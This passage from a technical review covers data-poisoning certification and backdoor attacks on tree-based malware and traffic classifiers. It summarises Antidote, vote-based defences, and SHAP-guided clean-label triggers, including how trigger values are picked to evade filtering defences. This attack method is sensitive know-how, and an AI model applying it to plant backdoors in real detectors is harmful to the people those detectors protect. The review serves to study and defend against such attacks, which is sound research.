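The ranges can be wider than the true ranges because Antidote may combine the best case for one quantity with the worst case for another, even when the two could never occur together. A "safe" verdict is still always correct, but a failure to prove safety doesn't mean that an attack exists.

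Most of the lost precision comes from step 3. When several splits remain, the faster version of Antidote merges the resulting groups of examples into a single pair. In one example from Drews and colleagues, two groups of five points, each with at most one malicious point, merge into a group of nine with up to five malicious points. A slower version keeps the groups separate, but their number can grow exponentially with depth.

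### How many predictions it proved safe

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets with trees of depth one to four. The two largest contained the same 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens, one in greyscale and the other in black and white. The team tried to prove that the predictions for 100 test images were robust to poisoning, with a limit of one hour per image.

| Images | Tree depth | Malicious examples allowed (n) | Predictions proved safe, out of 100 |
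|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 2 | 64 | 38 |
| Black and white | 3 | 64 | 52 with the slower version, 15 with the faster |
| Black and white | 4 | 128 | 1, with the faster version only |

An allowance of 64 examples is about 0.5% of the training set. Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that the most robust image Drews and colleagues describe was safe against an allowance of 192, or 1.5%. Checking that result by brute force would require building about 10⁴³² trees.

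Tree depth severely limited the method. On the black-and-white images with n = 64, the slower version averaged 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. Greyscale images are harder because each pixel offers many possible thresholds, and at depth 3 the slower version ran out of time on every one, even when the attacker could have contributed only 0.05% of the data.

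Shallow trees were good enough for this task, since a tree of depth 2 classified 97.6% of the greyscale test images correctly. But ones and sevens are easy to tell apart, and a malware detector would normally need many more splits.

### Flipped labels and altered features

Antidote originally covered only attackers who add training examples. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended Antidote to cover flipped labels, missing examples, and combinations of these with added examples. It focuses mainly on data distorted by human prejudice, but the same mathematics applies to deliberate attacks.

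If c of the N examples in a leaf have a certain label and the attacker may have flipped up to l labels, the true share of that label lies between (c − l)/N and (c + l)/N, capped at 0 and 1. Suppose a leaf holds 60 malicious files and 40 harmless ones, and the splits above it are not in doubt. The leaf still predicts "malicious" after an attacker deletes any 19 examples, because at least 41 malicious files remain against at most 40 harmless ones. The prediction is guaranteed against only nine flips, because each flip moves an example from one class to the other and a tenth could make the count 50 to 50.

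Meyer and colleagues have no separate category for altered features, but a proof that allows for one added and one missing example also covers one altered example, however much the attacker changed it, because undoing the change means deleting the altered example and putting the original back. The original Antidote left open whether an attacker could change a prediction by adding examples to clean data. A proof under the missing-example model rules this out for up to m added examples, because it shows that no set of up to m extra examples could change the prediction.

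The table shows the percentage of test predictions that Meyer and colleagues proved safe against label flips. They used trees of depth 2 for Adult Income and depth 1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | 0.1% flipped | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
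| Adult Income | 32,561 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – | – |

The blanks mark tests that needed more than 96 GB of memory. The budgets are small: 1% of the Drug Consumption data is about 13 labels. The sudden drop on that dataset is probably because a tree of depth 1 has only two leaves, so predictions pass or fail in large groups.

Predictions were harder to prove safe against altered examples than against the same number of flips. On COMPAS, with 0.1% of examples altered, about half of predictions were proved safe, compared with 71.5% for flips.

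An average can also hide a group with no certified predictions. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Meyer and colleagues could certify 50.4% of predictions for White women with 0.4% of labels flipped, but none for Black defendants, whose labels the tree's split separated less cleanly. Randomly altering the data and retraining also changed more predictions for Black defendants, so loose ranges did not account for the whole gap.

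Both versions of Antidote apply only to single trees, and extending them to a forest or a boosted ensemble would require following many trees at once. Later research has mostly turned to other models. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) says there are still few exact guarantees that use a model's inner workings, and lists Antidote's alongside those for nearest-neighbour and naive Bayes classifiers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) also finds little work on certifying models against changes to training data, and its own certificates are for neural networks. No new certificate specific to trees seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

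### Splitting the data and voting

A defender who can change the training procedure can get a guarantee by counting votes, without analysing the model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function turns each example into a number by a fixed rule, and the remainder when that number is divided by k determines which part the example goes into.

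The number depends only on the example, so adding or removing one example cannot move any other to a different part of the training set. One poisoned example therefore enters the training data of only one model. In an ordinary random forest, it enters the training data of nearly two thirds of the trees, so the forest's vote gives no such guarantee.

An attacker who corrupts one model can move its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between them by two. With two labels and an odd number of models, a prediction that wins by a votes to b is safe against up to (a − b − 1)/2 corrupted models.

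| Vote | Corrupted models it survives | Corrupted models that overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3–0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5–0 | 2 | 3 |
| 15–6 | 4 | 5 |
| 21–0 | 10 | 11 |

An altered example may move from one part of the training set to another, which affects two models. A unanimous vote of 21 models therefore withstands 10 added examples but only 5 altered ones. A flipped label affects only one model if the hash doesn't depend on labels.

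*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) points out that this count assumes the worst case, in which one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. This is realistic for a fully grown tree, where a leaf may contain a single training example, but pessimistic for a model that averages over many examples. An ensemble of such models can therefore often withstand more flipped labels than the guarantee states.

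A vote of k models can withstand at most k/2 corruptions, so a stronger guarantee needs more models, each trained on less data. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff with neural networks. With 60,000 handwritten digits split among 1,200 models, the vote was 95.85% accurate, and at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and safe against 448 additions or removals. With 3,000 models, the number of additions or removals rose to 509, but accuracy fell to 93.36%, and the average model on its own was right only half the time.

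On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered accuracy from 70% to 56%. The number of training-set changes that the predictions for half the images could withstand also fell, from nine to five. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantees by using each training example in several models, assigned in a fixed pattern.

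### Ensembles of random forests

The voting argument works for any type of model, but Anisetti and colleagues knew of no one who had applied it to random forests. They built ensembles of 3 to 21 forests, each trained on a different part of the data, and compared them with one forest trained on all of it.

The experiments used four datasets with balanced classes. The largest, on Android malware, had 11,607 training examples, and its features counted how often each sequence of three system calls occurred. The others covered spam (2,901 examples), the identification of musk molecules (1,628) and signs of diabetic eye disease (864).

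Anisetti and colleagues corrupted 10% to 35% of the training examples at random in four ways. They set some features to zero, replaced them with values typical of the opposite class, moved them outside their valid range, or flipped only the label. The three changes to features lowered a plain forest's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, while label flips lowered it by 9.2. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after label flips.

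| Dataset | Model | Clean | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 1 forest | 98.8 | 96.5 | 92.2 | 82.8 |
| Android malware | 3 forests | 98.5 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Android malware | 21 forests | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| Spam | 1 forest | 94.9 | 91.7 | 88.8 | 84.1 |
| Spam | 3 forests | 93.4 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| Spam | 21 forests | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 90.1 |
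| Musk | 1 forest | 91.9 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Musk | 3 forests | 91.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 80.2 |
| Musk | 21 forests | 88.2 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 |

Splitting the training set recovered most of the loss on the malware data, where 21 forests were still 96.5% accurate with 30% of the labels flipped. The gain was smaller on the eye-disease data, where flipping 25% of the labels lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 60.6% for one forest and from 67.6% to 64.0% for 21 forests.

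The best number of forests depends on how much poison the defender expects. With 10% of labels flipped, three forests beat both one forest and 21 on all three datasets in the table, and on the spam data 21 forests did worse than one. Against corrupted features, which a plain forest already tolerates, splitting only reduced accuracy. The extra computing was modest. Training the ensembles on the malware data took less time than training a single forest, because the forests trained in parallel, but memory use rose from about 1 GB to as much as 3.75 GB.

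Splitting the training set probably helps against random label flips because the forests share no examples and so make different mistakes, which lowers the correlation in Breiman's error bound. It does not reduce the proportion of false labels, since if 30% of all labels are false, about 30% are false in every part too. A single forest whose trees each train on a small random sample might gain much the same benefit, but Anisetti and colleagues did not test one.

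These results are also measured rather than proven. A unanimous vote of 21 forests is provably safe against 10 flipped labels, but 10% of the malware training set is about 1,160 labels. An attacker who clustered that many flips around a target could easily reach a majority of the forests.

Their method of splitting may weaken even the small guarantee. After hashing, they assign the examples in each part to the forests in turn, so every forest gets the same number. A flipped label doesn't change the assignments, because the hash uses only the features. But an added example can move later examples to different forests, so one addition may affect many models.

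### What the guarantees leave out

Certified poisoning budgets are small compared with the poisoning rates in most attack experiments. Even if the models voted unanimously, a defender would need more than 52,000 of them, each trained on about 50 files, to guarantee the result against added files amounting to 1% of the EMBER2024 training set. Antidote does not need these extra models because it leaves the training procedure unchanged, but its proofs cover only shallow trees and poisoning of up to about 1% of the data. Calzavara and colleagues later tested bagging, a related defence, against Timber, and left defences designed specifically for tree ensembles to future work.

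A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction would stay the same, not that it is right. Meyer and colleagues note that their tool may certify that a model will always give the wrong label. Their tree for COMPAS was only 64% accurate, so some of its certified predictions may well have been wrong. The proof assumes a limit on how many examples the attacker contributed, and it no longer applies if the attacker exceeded that limit.

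*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. That condition may fail in malware detection. If the trigger consists of feature values common in harmless files, adding it to malware could change the classification without any poisoning, and a guarantee about the training data would not prevent that.

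## Explanation-guided backdoors in malware classifiers, 2020–2021

Severi and colleagues designed two kinds of trigger for malware classifiers, one of which consists of feature values common in harmless files.

With both kinds, the attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and submits them to a labelling platform, where antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware.

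StingRay's attacker had to poison the training data separately for each target, whereas a backdoor also works for malware written after the poisoning. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) write in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* that Severi and colleagues were the first to investigate clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

### How a tree model learns the trigger

Suppose ten files in a training set of 600,000 share an unusual combination of values, and eight of them are malicious. If an attacker adds 6,000 harmless files with the same combination, almost every file that has it will be harmless. A tree can separate this group with a few splits, and the resulting leaf will predict "harmless" for any malware with the same values.

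In a boosted ensemble, one such leaf is not enough. Other trees test features that the attacker has not changed, and those features still raise the malware's score. The trigger has to lower the score by more than they raise it. This is easier if there are many poisoned files, if few clean files lie near them in feature space, or if the model already had low confidence in that region. To find suitable regions, the attacker needs to know how each feature affects the model's classification.

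Severi and colleagues obtained this information from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method for explaining individual predictions. SHAP divides the score that a model gives a file among the file's features. The score is on a log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% probability that the file is malicious and a negative number means that it is probably harmless. If φ₀ is a baseline score and φ₁ to φ_M are the contributions of the M features, then

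score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M.

The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. In principle, one adds the features to the calculation in every possible order and averages the change in score that each feature causes. Suppose the baseline is 0, and the score is −1.0 with feature A alone, 0.4 with feature B alone, and −0.2 with both. If A comes first, it contributes −1.0 and B contributes 0.8. If B comes first, it contributes 0.4 and A contributes −0.6. On average A contributes −0.8 and B contributes 0.6, which add up to −0.2. A therefore pushes the file toward "harmless" and B toward "malicious".

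Severi (2024), in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, gives an example from a real classifier in which a harmless file had a score of −0.15, equivalent to a 46% probability of being malicious. The version number of the file's linker, the tool that assembles a program's parts, pushed the score strongly toward "harmless", while the number of sections that were both readable and executable pushed it toward "malicious".

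SHAP can explain both trees and neural networks, so the attacker doesn't need gradients, which trees lack. But it explains a model that is already trained and doesn't predict how that model would change if its owner retrained it on poisoned data, so the attacker still chooses the trigger by rule of thumb.

### Choosing the features and their values

Severi and colleagues ranked features in two ways, both based on adding up SHAP values over the whole dataset. LargeSHAP keeps the signs, so a large negative total marks a feature that generally pushes the classifier toward "harmless". LargeAbsSHAP adds the absolute values, which measures influence in either direction. A feature with a SHAP value of 1 for half of the files and −1 for the other half has a LargeSHAP total of zero, but LargeAbsSHAP ranks it highly.

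The attacker then gives each chosen feature a value that already occurs in harmless training files. In the independent strategy, the attacker picks the most influential features with LargeAbsSHAP and chooses a value for each one separately. One way to choose, MinPopulation, takes the rarest value. The other, CountAbsSHAP, takes the value v with the lowest

1/c(v) + Σ|S(v)|,

where c(v) is the number of times the value occurs and Σ|S(v)| is the sum of its SHAP values, ignoring signs, over all the files that have it. The first term penalises very rare values, and the second penalises values that strongly affect the verdict.

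Severi and colleagues intended CountAbsSHAP as a compromise between rare and common values, but the formula favors rare ones because its second term grows with every file that has the value. If the average absolute SHAP value is 0.02, a value found in one file scores 1.02, one found in ten files scores 0.3, and one found in 1,000 files scores about 20. The attacker would choose the value found in ten files because it has the lowest score.

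Rare values chosen separately soon produce a combination that no real file has. In their tests, this happened after only three or four features.

The combined strategy chooses features and values together. The attacker picks the feature that pushes most strongly toward "harmless", then gives it a value that is common and also pushes that way. The attacker then repeats the procedure using only the files that have this value, so each new value occurs together with the earlier ones in real files. With triggers of up to 32 features, hundreds or thousands of existing files had the whole combination.

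### An attacker with full knowledge and control

The first model attacked was the LightGBM classifier released with the original EMBER dataset. It had 100 trees with 31 leaves each and was trained on 600,000 Windows files, half of them malicious. Without poisoning, it missed 1.67% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.12% of harmless files.

The table shows the percentage of triggered malware that the poisoned classifier still detected, averaged over five runs. A low figure means a successful attack. Severi and colleagues counted only malware that the clean classifier had recognised, so the baseline is 100%.

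| Features in the trigger | Poisoned files | Independent, CountAbsSHAP | Independent, MinPopulation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,000 | 40.3 | 30.9 | 54.3 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 30.9 | 32.0 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 10.1 | 20.6 | 37.3 |
| 8 | 6,000 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 23.7 |
| 8 | 12,000 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 17.8 |
| 16 | 1,500 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 6,000 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The best attack got more than 97% of malware past the classifier, using 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and a trigger of eight features out of 2,351. Accuracy on clean files and the false positive rate each changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor.

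The combined strategy was the weakest with four or eight features but the strongest with 16 features and 1,500 poisoned files. Two criticisms by Tian and colleagues may explain this. They argue that a crowded region weakens a backdoor because the model also has to fit the clean files there, and that triggers made of influential values work to some extent without any poisoning, as an evasion attack. A longer combined trigger contains more values that push the classifier toward "harmless", so it probably gains more from evasion. Severi and colleagues did not report how much triggered malware the clean LightGBM classifier missed, so their results do not separate the effect of poisoning from that of evasion.

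A neural network trained on the same data was harder to attack. With a 16-feature trigger and 6,000 poisoned files, the network detected 11% to 37% of triggered malware, depending on the strategy, while LightGBM detected at most 0.2%. This may be because a tree can isolate a rare combination of feature values with a few threshold tests, whereas a network usually responds to many features at once. For the network, the size of the trigger mattered more than the number of poisoned files. With a 128-feature trigger, the combined attack reduced its detection rate for triggered malware to less than 1%.

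### Weaker attackers

Severi and colleagues then restricted what the attacker knew and could change. The table gives results for LightGBM with 1% poisoning. The 17 editable features are those their tool could reliably change in real Windows programs.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Features they can change | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | The model and all its training data | Any; trigger uses 8 | 2.8% |
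| Data-limited | The type of model and 20% of the training data | Any; trigger uses 16 | About 4% |
| Transfer | Not the model; uses a neural network as a surrogate | Any; trigger uses 16 | About 18% |
| Constrained | The model and all its training data | 17 editable features | 55.8% |
| Constrained, black-box | Only the model's answers to queries | 17 editable features | 44.6% |
| Constrained, transfer | Not the model; uses a surrogate | 17 editable features | 54.5% |
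| Constrained, transfer, data-limited | Not the model; uses a neural network trained on 20% of the data | 17 editable features | About 89% |

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker could see only a fifth of the training data, since a small sample was enough to show which features were influential. It weakened more when the attacker had no access to the model, but a trigger designed on a neural network still worked well against the trees. This is stronger evidence that attacks transfer between models than the experiments by Demontis and colleagues provided, although a backdoor is easier to achieve than their availability attacks because it only has to change the model's response to one unusual pattern.

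Limiting the attack to 17 editable features weakened it much more. The share of malware detected rose from a few per cent to about half, though Severi and colleagues called the loss slight. They found that doubling the poison to 2% of the training set made up for most of it.

The black-box attacker estimated SHAP values by querying the model many times, which takes a lot of computing. Severi and colleagues described this attacker as slightly weaker than one with direct access to the model, but in the table it is stronger. The 55.8% comes from their tests of defences, which apparently used a less successful run, so differences of about ten points between attackers may mean little.

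The weakest attacker also switched to the combined strategy. Detection fell by about 10.8 points with 1% poisoning and by about 40 points with 4% (24,000 files). Lack of knowledge only partly explains the small drop at 1%, because in the tests of defences, a combined attack with full knowledge and the same 17 features lowered detection by only 16.8 points at that poisoning rate.

Every attacker in the table knows which features the classifier uses, including the one called black-box. Severi and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Hiding features from the attacker was the most effective restriction on StingRay's attack on a linear Android detector, but Severi and colleagues did not test this restriction against their backdoors.

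In a commercial training set, a 1% poisoning rate could mean 100,000 or more poisoned files. But they are different programs that share only a trigger, so a near-duplicate filter would probably miss most of them.

### Putting the trigger into working files

Most EMBER features are hashed, meaning that the feature extractor assigns items such as text strings to a fixed number of buckets and records totals for each bucket. Editing a program to produce chosen totals would be very hard, so Severi and colleagues discarded the hashed features, which left 35. Some of those depend on each other. For instance, adding a writable section to a program also raises its total number of sections. They then removed features that several others affect, which left 17, including file size, version numbers and the number of web addresses in the file.

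They added the triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the modified programs in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors programs for malicious behaviour. The table combines counts from the paper with some that appear in full only in Severi's thesis.

| Programs | Trigger could not be added | Sandbox verdict: harmless | Sandbox verdict: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, unaltered | – | 100 | 0 |
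| Harmless, LightGBM trigger | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Harmless, neural network trigger | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Malicious, unaltered | – | 7 | 93 |
| Malicious, LightGBM trigger | 23 | 30 | 47 |
| Malicious, neural network trigger | 33 | 23 | 44 |

More than 90% of the failures occurred because the program was already larger than the file size in the trigger. To produce 6,000 poisoned programs at the LightGBM trigger's failure rate, an attacker would need about 8,000 harmless ones, which is a modest increase.

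The trigger did more damage to malware. Of the 77 malicious programs that received the LightGBM trigger, 47 (61%) still behaved maliciously. This would not stop a careful attacker, who can test each program before releasing it. Severi and colleagues also note that attackers could write their own software to suit the trigger.

The sandbox test doesn't prove that the harmless programs still worked, since a broken program also looks harmless. But like Chen and colleagues' apps, a broken program can still serve as poison. Severi and colleagues scanned the altered programs with two antivirus products, ESET and Norton, and neither changed its verdict on any harmless one. This is encouraging for the attacker, but VirusTotal uses many more products, and any one of them could keep a file out of EMBER2024's harmless class.

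### A random forest for PDF files

Severi and colleagues tested the combined attack on a random forest that detects malicious PDF files. They used 10,000 files from the Contagio collection, half of them malicious, and represented each file with 135 features. Without poisoning, the forest missed 0.2% of malicious files and flagged 0.25% of harmless ones.

The researchers edited the files with an existing tool and then extracted the features again, in case an edit had changed something else. Because of bugs in the tool, the trigger could use only 30 of the 35 features that were supposed to be editable, and the researchers could poison only the files that the tool edited correctly.

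With 1.5% of the training set poisoned (at most 150 files), the forest detected an average of 21.09% of triggered malware. At lower poisoning rates, the results varied widely across the 50 runs. Severi and colleagues attributed this variation to the small dataset and the limited choice of files to poison.

Forests had tolerated scattered label errors because different trees made different mistakes, but a backdoor teaches the trees the same mistake. This trigger covered 22% of the 135 features, so random feature selection would seldom exclude all of it from a split. If each split chose among 11 random features, a common setting that is about the square root of the total, at least one trigger feature would be available at 94% of splits.

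The result does not show that forests are generally as vulnerable as boosted trees. The PDF trigger covered a much larger part of the input than the triggers in the Windows attacks with editable features, which changed less than 1% of the features. A trigger that large, made of values typical of harmless files, might also disguise some malware without poisoning.

The strategy also worked against Drebin's linear Android detector. Severi and colleagues designed the trigger using a LightGBM surrogate, and with 2% poisoning, the detector caught 42.9% of triggered malware.

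### Three ways to filter the training set

Severi and colleagues tested three defences that remove suspicious files before training. They assumed the defender knew that the attacker would use influential features, so all three defences examined only the 32 most important features.

The first defense, spectral signatures, finds the main direction in which the harmless files vary and removes the 15% with the most extreme scores along it. The second, HDBSCAN, is a clustering method that looks for dense groups, because poisoned files share a trigger and should lie close together. The third, an isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags files as anomalies if only a few splits separate them from the rest.

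The table shows the results for LightGBM with 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 editable features.

| Attack | Defence | Detected before | Detected after | Poisoned files removed | Clean harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, CountAbsSHAP | Spectral signatures | 55.8% | 66.8% | 961 | 44,999 |
| Independent, CountAbsSHAP | HDBSCAN | 55.8% | 70.6% | 3,372 | 93,430 |
| Independent, CountAbsSHAP | Isolation forest | 55.8% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
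| Independent, MinPopulation | Spectral signatures | 59.4% | 71.2% | 962 | 45,000 |
| Independent, MinPopulation | HDBSCAN | 59.4% | 74.2% | 3,825 | 102,251 |
| Independent, MinPopulation | Isolation forest | 59.4% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Combined | Spectral signatures | 83.2% | 79.3% | 328 | 45,000 |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 83.2% | 84.3% | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Combined | Isolation forest | 83.2% | 83.7% | 204 | 8,927 |

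Using a chosen subset of the features, the isolation forest removed every poisoned file from both independent attacks, along with about 4% of the clean harmless files. It found only about 1% of the poisoned files when it examined all the features.

Spectral signatures did little better than removing files at random. Removing 15% of the harmless files at random would have caught about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned ones. HDBSCAN caught more than half of the poisoned files from the independent attacks but also discarded about a third of the clean harmless files.

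None of the three defenses could pick out the poisoned files in the combined attack. The isolation forest removed about 3% of the poisoned files and 3% of the clean ones, no better than random selection. HDBSCAN and spectral signatures did worse than random. The poisoned files resemble a large group of genuine programs, so they are neither outliers nor unusually close together.

The better strategy for an attacker therefore depends on whether the victim filters its data. Without a filter, the independent attack with CountAbsSHAP got 44% of triggered malware past the classifier, and the combined attack got 17% past. With the isolation forest filtering the data, the independent attack's share fell below 1%, while the combined attack's fell only to 16%.

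The same results help test the criticism that the triggers can evade detection without poisoning. After the isolation forest had removed all the poison, the classifier detected 99% of malware carrying the independent triggers, so those triggers seem to do little by themselves. This inference fails if Severi and colleagues had already excluded malware that the trigger alone disguised, and their definition leaves unclear whether they did. The results don't test the combined trigger in this way because most of its poison stayed in the training set.

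### A later defence and a test on newer data

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, proposed a defence that also worked against the combined attack. It needs no trusted clean data and works as follows:

1. The defender sorts the files labelled harmless into clusters, using only the 16 most important features.
2. They assume that the largest cluster is clean, because an attacker wants to add as few files as possible, and train a model on that cluster and all the malware.
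3. They measure the model's error on each remaining cluster, add the 5% of clusters with the lowest error to the training data, and retrain.
4. They repeat step 3 until 80% of the clusters are in the training data.
5. They discard the remaining clusters, or only those whose error falls unusually sharply once the model trains on them.

The last test assumes that a model not trained on the trigger will make large errors on the poisoned cluster, and that these errors will disappear once the model learns the trigger.

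They tested the defence on a tenth of the EMBER training data. At 4% poisoning, discarding clusters with a sharp drop in error cut the independent attacks' success rate from 98.7% to 7.0% and the combined attack's from 49.0% to 1.5%. The defended classifiers wrongly flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of harmless files. Keeping the suspicious files but overwriting their important features lowered false alarms to between 1.6% and 1.9%, but often made the attacks more successful. At 0.5% poisoning, it raised the combined attack's success rate from 3.9% to 19.9%.

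These figures are averages of only two runs. Severi and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who knew about the defence could add unimportant features to the trigger to keep the poisoned files from clustering together. They expected this to weaken the attack, but did not test it.

The success of the original attacks depends heavily on the dataset and on which harmless files carry the trigger. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues repeated the attacks on LightGBM with 1% poisoning, using samples from the 2018 and 2024 editions of EMBER. They kept the trigger's features fixed and changed only the method of choosing values, so their "combined" attack reproduces only half of the original strategy. They also compared poisoning random harmless files with poisoning those that most resembled malware, a technique from a later backdoor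 attack. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Harmless files poisoned | MinPopulation | CountAbsSHAP | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2018 | Random | 77.7 | 69.7 | 46.9 |
| EMBER 2018 | Similar to malware | 97.9 | 98.9 | 86.9 |
| EMBER 2024, 64-bit Windows files | Random | 15.7 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| EMBER 2024, 64-bit Windows files | Similar to malware | 99.1 | 99.0 | 72.3 |

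The attack was far weaker on the 2024 data when it used randomly chosen harmless files, as in the original experiments. Choosing harmless files that resembled malware more than offset this loss. These files are harder to classify, so the model learns to rely on the trigger, whereas an ordinary harmless file can already be identified by its other features.

Utomo and colleagues confirmed that an isolation forest finds almost all the poison made with MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP and less than 3% of the poison made with combined selection. They also found that an attacker can make the poison harder to detect without weakening the attack much. One of their own methods picks values that have little influence on the verdict and occur together in real files. On the 2024 data, with files similar to malware, it succeeded 98.9% of the time, and the isolation forest removed only 10.3% of the poison.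 They tested these triggers only in feature space.

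## Backdoors in other tree-based models, 2020–2026

Windows programs are hard to edit, and Severi and colleagues could reliably change only 17 of their detector's 2,351 features. Android apps are easier because an attacker can safely add permissions to an app's manifest. An attacker on a network can add connections but cannot remove any. Someone who supplies a table of bank customers can write anything in it, including the labels.

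### Four features in an Android app

*Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Based Android Malware Detectors* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested a backdoor on four well-known detectors. The trigger had four features, and the poison made up 0.3% of the training data. Up to 99% of 750 malicious apps carrying the trigger got past a detector. In a training set of 16,000 apps, the size used for KuafuDet, 0.3% would be 48 apps.

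According to He and colleagues, the attacker chooses the trigger with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm scores many candidate triggers, then combines and randomly alters the best to produce the next batch. It needs only these scores, not gradients, so it works against trees. It also avoids an exhaustive search, which would be slow even for small triggers, since a detector with 175 editable features has about 38 million possible sets of four features.

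Li and colleagues rejected the assumption, common in work on images, that the attacker controls how the victim collects or labels data. Their method includes a step meant to ensure that the poisoned apps are labelled "harmless". According to He and colleagues, these apps are mislabelled, which suggests that they are malicious apps the labellers fail to recognise. The Windows attack instead used harmless programs that carried the trigger and kept their correct labels. Relying on labellers' mistakes is harder, because some antivirus engines usually still flag disguised malware.

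Li and colleagues write that they inject the backdoor without access to the training data, but He and colleagues classify the attack as requiring perfect knowledge of the data, features and classifier. Both descriptions could be fair if the attacker contributes apps only as an outsider but scores candidate triggers on the victim's model or a close copy of it.

The 99% is the highest rate across four detectors, so it doesn't show how well the attack works on a random forest. A very small trigger could be harder to plant in a forest because each split considers only some of the features, though a deep tree would usually have an opportunity to use the trigger. With 195 features and 14 considered at each split, at least one of four trigger features would be available at about 26% of splits, far fewer than for the much larger PDF trigger. Over a path of ten splits, the chance that at least one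 trigger feature becomes available rises to about 95%.

### Extra connections in network traffic

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, extended the explanation-guided approach to classifiers that detect malicious network traffic. They used logs from Zeek, a monitoring program that records each connection's ports, protocol, duration, and number of packets and bytes. They grouped each internal computer's connections by 30-second window and destination port, and turned each group into one row of counts, totals, minimums and maximums. An attacker can change these numbers only indirectly, by making extra connections.

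The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker ranks the features by importance and keeps the top eight. They can do this by querying the victim's classifier and calculating SHAP values, or by training a decision tree on traffic of their own and seeing which features it relies on.
2. They choose a high value for each feature, at the 95th percentile of malicious traffic, because extra connections can raise a total but not lower it.
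3. They find the real group of malicious connections that comes closest to these values.
4. They cut from its log an unbroken run of connections that produces similar values. This run is the trigger.
5. They make the same connections, in the same order, alongside harmless traffic that will enter the training data. Later they make them alongside malicious traffic.

This trigger comes from malicious traffic, whereas the Windows triggers consisted of values found in harmless files. A cleanly trained classifier is unlikely to classify such traffic as harmless, so if the attack succeeds, the poison is probably the cause. However, an analyst might recognise the poisoned connections and label them malicious. The attacker cannot set labels, and the experiments assume that the poisoned traffic keeps the label "harmless".

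Severi and colleagues tested gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, but not a random forest. Their main dataset contains about nine million connections recorded on a university network, some from the Neris botnet. The attacker had a 15% sample of the connections from the last of three recording periods. The attack on the boosted trees succeeded up to 70% of the time with 0.1% of the training rows poisoned and 95% of the time with 1% poisoned. The neural network was harder to attack, as it was with the Windows files.

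Choosing the features with the attacker's own decision tree worked better on average than choosing them with SHAP. The attacker therefore doesn't need to query the victim's classifier, which would cost money and risk discovery. This makes the attack considerably easier to carry out than the original Windows version, which relied on SHAP.

Severi and colleagues also tried to make the trigger less conspicuous. One method removed every connection the eight features didn't require. Another used a Bayesian network, a model of how the fields in a log depend on one another, to fill in the fields the trigger left open. If the trigger required the TCP protocol and port 80, for example, the model would draw a plausible service, connection state and packet count from the attacker's sample. With at least 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the original trigger and both stealthier versions each succeeded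 more than 80% of the time against the boosted trees. The researchers acknowledged that the Bayesian network could produce TCP connections that are impossible in practice.

An isolation forest trained on clean traffic detected the poison very poorly, with F1 scores below 0.02. The filter might have done better if restricted to the most important features, which made it effective against the independent attacks on Windows files. The network study doesn't mention trying this.

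The backdoor also worked in tests where the attacker disguised video traffic as chat or file transfers, as an employee might do to use a banned application. These tests were small, and in the chat experiment 0.1% of the training set was a single row. All the traffic datasets were published between 2014 and 2018. The original Windows attacks were far less successful on newer data, and this backdoor may be too.

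### CatBack and tables with categories

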